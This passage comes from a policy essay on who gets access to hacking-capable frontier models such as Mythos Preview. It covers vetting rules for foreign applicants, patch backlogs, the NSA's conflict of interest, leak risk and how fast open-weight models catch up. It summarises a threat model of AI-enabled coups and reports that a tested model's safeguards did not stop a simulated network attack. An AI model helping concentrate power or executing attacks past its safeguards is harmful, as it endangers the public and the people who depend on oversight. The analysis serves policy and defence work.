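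The US government may weaken this power by using it. Macron warned that American AI companies could lose value if their government switched off access, and said France would spend more on its own AI industry in case cooperation failed. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian developer, told Axios that governments were deciding to work with American technology where they could and "build around what we can't".

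### The allies' case

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued at the G7 that European access was in America's interest too. "We use each other's trusted technology," she said, and noted that the two financial systems are connected. An attack on a bank in Frankfurt could stop payments to New York, and a flaw in German industrial software could shut down a factory in Ohio. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz went further, saying that the potential of the new technologies "should be available for all countries", according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026).

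The argument is weaker for widely used American software, since allies get the fixes even without access to the model. They need access most to check the software they write themselves and the setup of their own networks, which American companies are unlikely to examine.

Allied countries that have access still worry about depending on it. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, said the June directive showed how countries "can be put in an extremely vulnerable position" if someone cuts off their access. A hospital that plans its security around a model may have dismissed the consultants who used to do the work, so losing the model overnight could leave the hospital worse off than if it had never had access.

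Allies also object to being left out of the decisions. Macron said it was a "good thing" that US officials recognised the danger of frontier models, but called their reaction "strictly nationalist". Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted strategic partners to help set similar standards instead of having controls imposed on them. Joint standards could still leave Washington in charge. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind used the G7 lunch to propose a US-led coalition on AI rules, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Mensch warned that American companies could become unassailable abroad by owning and enforcing the standards.

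### Four rules for foreign applicants

Chanda Mwale is the hypothetical head of security for a network of 12 public hospitals in Zambia, which has no alliance with the United States. A contractor in Lusaka wrote the hospitals' patient record system, so no Glasswing partner will check it. Mwale has found what looks like a serious flaw and wants a model to write an exploit that proves it. One of her two colleagues has a certificate in offensive security.

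**Nationality.** Under a rule like the June directive, Mwale is refused whatever evidence she has. She could get access only if the developer applied for and received an export licence to serve her. The rule is easier to apply to gated models than it was to Fable, because approved teams are small and the developer can ask each member for a passport. But the rule doesn't exclude dangerous Americans, so the developer still has to vet everyone it lets through.

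**A list of allied states** would favour a hospital in Paris over Mwale's, even if the Paris hospital had worse security. She would again be refused unless the scheme also admitted individual organisations, as Reuters' sources suggested the G7 version might. If the list were published, she would at least know that more certificates wouldn't help and that her government would have to negotiate. A list would suit a danger that depends on the state, such as a law that lets officials seize the model. It is less suitable for judging hospitals, and a government can add or remove countries for reasons unrelated to security.

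Under **mutual recognition**, countries accept one another's vetting. For example, Britain could check a firm's testers and their security clearances, and American developers would accept the result. British developers would accept American approvals in turn. The local authority can read company registers and criminal records that a reviewer in San Francisco can't. About 30 countries already do something similar with security certificates for IT products under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, though only at the lower levels of assurance. The standards that the G7 leaders agreed to share are for assessing models, so vetting people would need separate ones.

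An attacker could apply wherever the checks are weakest. If nine countries each wrongly admit 2% of dangerous applicants and a tenth admits 20%, the average is 3.8%, but a dangerous applicant who can register a company in the tenth country has a 20% chance of being admitted. A government could also vouch for a front company run by its own spies. Member countries would need to inspect one another's checks and be able to stop recognising approvals from a country that did them badly.

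If Zambia has no vetting authority that the other members trust, Mwale is refused because of her government's shortcomings, not her own. The members could avoid this by letting an authority in another country, such as South Africa or Britain, examine her network. That authority would know less about Zambian records, but multiple developers could rely on its assessment.

**Individual assessment** gives Mwale her best chance, because reviewers look at her hospitals. She can name her team, show that she has authority to test the record system and explain why nobody else will do it. Anthropic's criteria for Red Team Access work roughly like this. But a poor hospital with few online records will find it harder to meet the security requirements and supply evidence that reviewers can check. If a reviewer can't confirm that a genuine document is real, they may refuse her, which would exclude her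 as firmly as a nationality rule.

Mutual recognition and individual assessment work better together than either does alone. A developer could accept a trusted foreign authority's findings about identity, ownership and criminal records, then do its own review of the applicant's project and security. Applicants from countries without such an authority could apply directly to the developer. Governments could reserve nationality bans for specific threats and give each ban an end date and, where possible, a published reason.

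Mwale might still fail on security, since three people can't protect a dangerous model as well as a large bank can. An approved team abroad could then test the patient record system for her, but her hospitals would have to trust foreigners with knowledge of its weaknesses.

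## What follows when few institutions hold the capability

Restricting a dangerous capability to a few institutions can do two kinds of harm, apart from its effects on competition and on allied countries. Defenders without access stay exposed to flaws they could have found with it, and the institutions with access gain power over everyone else. Approving access for several hundred more hospitals, for example, would reduce the exposure but do almost nothing to limit those institutions' power.

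### What defenders found and fixed

Anthropic runs a public dashboard and ledger of the flaws Claude has found in open-source software. The table compares the May figures, recorded by Openwall (2026) and by VulnCheck, a firm that sells data on software flaws, with those Anthropic (2026) published in November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
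| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws with a fix | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a fix | 6% | 12% |

Between the two dates, the number of reported flaws rose by about 3,500 and the number of fixes by about 530. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the rest, even if nobody reported another flaw. The real backlog is smaller, because some reports are mistaken or describe flaws too minor to fix.

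Many possible flaws have not reached a maintainer. By November, six outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. Anthropic had sent maintainers another 3,225 without this check. Roughly 28,000 had been neither checked nor sent to maintainers, and Anthropic says human review limits the pace. In May, some maintainers also asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches, according to Anthropic, as quoted by longform.social.

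Some of Anthropic's figures are doubtful. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, a September review for VulnCheck, points out that the dashboard counted 421 fixes while the ledger showed only 202. Part of the difference may be due to Anthropic's waiting period before it reveals a flaw's details. Garrity also questions whether over 90% of the findings are real, because the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. That is weak evidence because, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic also withdraws an entry when the flaw was already known or when an edit creates a new entry.

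Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is more worrying. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. A volunteer with 20 reports marked urgent can't tell which to fix first.

Organisations with their own engineers did better at fixing bugs. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Anthropic reported that one release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

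For widely used open-source software, adding people to repair flaws would probably help more than approving more users of the capability. Another hundred firms scanning the same code would mostly add to the backlog of unrepaired flaws. Anthropic's $35 million in credits for open-source security can help volunteers draft patches, but the credits don't pay them for the time they spend checking that those patches don't break anything.

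Nobody at Anthropic or Mozilla will examine private code such as the billing system that Joan Pruitt suspects or the patient record system in Chanda Mwale's hospitals. Someone with permission to test those systems needs access to the model, or an approved team to do the testing for them. Approving a user does the most good when that user or their client can fix the flaws the model finds.

A fix also has to reach the people who need it. Attackers can compare the old code with the new to work out what was wrong, and Anthropic found that Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches. A hospital that takes three months to install updates may be in more danger after a fix comes out than before, and may need a technician more urgently than access to a model.

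### Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities

Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register) gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance, partly to help these organisations get cybersecurity tools. Community banks welcomed the promised help, according to American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models*.

There is little public evidence that the promise has been kept. In August, SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Has Changed the Critical Infrastructure Threat Equation* still described the work as a task for CISA. No public report appears to name a rural hospital, community bank or local utility that received a covered frontier model through the order. CISA's binding directives apply to federal agencies, so it can't use one to make a developer serve a hospital.

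CISA had also lost roughly a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, and the president's budget proposed cutting up to 766 more jobs, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). But its acting director had told employees that the agency planned to hire.

Big banks with Mythos passed findings to community and regional banks that lacked it, Tolomia (2026) reports in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*.

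### Which US agencies had Mythos

CISA, the agency responsible for widening access, had trouble getting access itself. In April, Axios reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, although the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, regarded Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. CISA did not have the model then. According to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the agency got full access only in June, about two months after Project Glasswing began. Even then, it had no clear guidance from the White House.

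Officials had discussed making CISA the hub for scanning federal networks with Mythos, according to Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026). An anonymous source told CPO Magazine that a CISA team was scanning government software with the model and had found a "large number" of flaws. If the source is right, the two-month delay probably left some of those flaws open for longer.

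The NSA's access was not guaranteed either. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that parts of the agency lost the model after the Commerce Department's June directive. The agency's red teams had used Mythos to test its own networks. A US official told a journalist at The Economist that they had been allowed to use it only through Project Glasswing, a private company's access programme.

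In August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The agency has good reasons to want this, since it can't set a sensible threshold for dangerous hacking ability without using the models, and it defends military networks that rivals attack. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, had said in May that it would be "insane" for spy agencies to lack early access (Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026)).

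But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks. Defense One reports that officials told The New York Times the agency was assessing how well Mythos could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

### When the gatekeeper also uses the model

Under the executive order, the NSA's director decides which models it covers, and the government can get early access to those models and help choose the other partners. The NSA can therefore influence who is excluded from a capability that it uses itself. The order calls for limits on how the government uses the models it receives early, but does not specify them.

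This creates a conflict of interest. Suppose the NSA wants to enter a foreign network through a flaw in a common router. Every new partner that scans the router might find the flaw and have it fixed, so the agency has a reason to keep the group small. Keeping flaws secret was dangerous before these models existed. The NSA is widely reported to have kept a flaw in Windows secret for years before EternalBlue, its tool for exploiting the flaw, leaked in 2017. Weeks later, the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue against computers around the world, including those of British hospitals. Microsoft had already released a fix, but many organisations had not installed it.

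No public evidence shows that the NSA has kept anyone off the list of trusted partners to protect its own operations, and other agencies also have a say. But outsiders can't check this while the framework and the list are secret.

A developer that controls access to its own model holds a similar combination of powers. Anthropic chooses who may use Mythos and needs nobody's approval to use it itself. By November, outside firms had confirmed about 4,100 more flaws than Anthropic had passed on to maintainers after the firms' review. Some were already known, but an employee or intruder who copied the rest would have many ways into other people's systems.

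Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each flaw it has reported or plans to report. Outsiders can later use the fingerprint to confirm that the company did not alter the details, but not to find out whether anyone exploited the flaw in the meantime.

A developer has no police or army, which makes it less dangerous than a state, but voters can't remove its executives. Developers and states now restrain each other to some extent. Anthropic refused to relax its limits on certain military uses, and when the Pentagon retaliated, a judge temporarily blocked parts of the retaliation. A credentialing body could separate the powers further, because it could decide who gets a model without running one itself. Its members might still use the model in their own work, so the people who decide on access would need some independence from the members.

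### Spreading the capability among independent institutions

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the broader case against exclusive access in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. People who seize power have usually needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. Sufficiently advanced AI might do their work instead. If only a few executives or officials controlled AI that excelled at hacking, weapons design and strategy, nobody else might be able to stop them. The report therefore recommends sharing such capabilities with several independent institutions, which could check one another.

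Mythos is far from the systems that most worry them, because a model that breaks into computers can't occupy a capital by itself. Their argument still matters for decisions about access now, because a group that already had exclusive control of a much stronger model might refuse to share it.

Independence matters more here than the number of institutions. CISA and the NSA both answer to the president, so giving the model to both offers little protection against a president who wants to misuse it. Security staff who work for Congress or a state government would offer more protection, as would a rival developer with a comparable model. A national security directive in June encouraged agencies to buy AI from several suppliers, according to Defense One. That makes the government less dependent on any one company, but does not give anyone outside the executive branch a way to check what the government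 does.

### The case for a small circle

Each organisation with access to a dangerous capability is another place from which it can leak. If each had an independent 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 5% with 5 organisations, 40% with 50 and 87% with 200.

Giving hundreds of defenders direct control of the model would add a lot of risk. Most of them could instead get scanning services, findings from approved users and help with repairs. Adding a few independent watchdogs would add little risk, though even a small group can leak, as Anthropic found with Mythos Preview in April.

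Limiting access to a few institutions also helps preserve the head start that Glasswing was meant to give defenders, which Mozilla used well. The White House opposed expanding Glasswing in April and could cite both arguments. But the time to patch is useful only while attackers lack a comparable model.

### How long a gate lasts

In April, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, predicted that open-weight models would catch up at finding bugs in about six months (Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*). Three months later, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. CNBC described it as having largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 (reprinted by ChinaTechNews).

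Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than the most capable models. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers asked models to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so for 20 flaws on average. Kimi K3 did complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it.

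In August another Chinese developer, Z.ai, delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. It gave selected security partners access in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

In the latest measurement, from 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a gap of four to seven months for earlier open-weight models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two organisations used different tests, so the figures don't show that the gap has widened since July.

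If a gap of six or seven months also applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have appeared in October or November 2026, but these tests do not establish that one did. Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance, and AISI cautioned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would match Mythos Preview.

But attackers don't need an equivalent to do damage. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 per release.

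Limits on who can use AI for hacking seem to last months rather than years. Almost seven months after Glasswing began, only about one in eight of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported were fixed. More repair staff would allow more flaws to be fixed while access is limited.

Vetting also becomes less useful once anyone can download a model with similar capabilities. A criminal can run GLM-5.3 on rented computers without applying to anyone. Pruitt can do the same, so refusing her a gated model that is no better at her task protects almost nobody. Developers should review their tiers whenever a strong open-weight model comes out, and relax the requirements for capabilities that it already provides.

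These measurements don't apply to biology, because AISI tested only cyber capabilities. Defenders can't protect people from a pathogen as quickly as they can patch software, so restricting access for only six months would be much less reassuring in biology.

Institutions with access to restricted models can keep their power even though each capability eventually spreads, because staying six months ahead preserves their advantage over everyone else. By the time the public can download something like Mythos Preview, Anthropic and its partners will be using newer models, and the NSA probably will be too.
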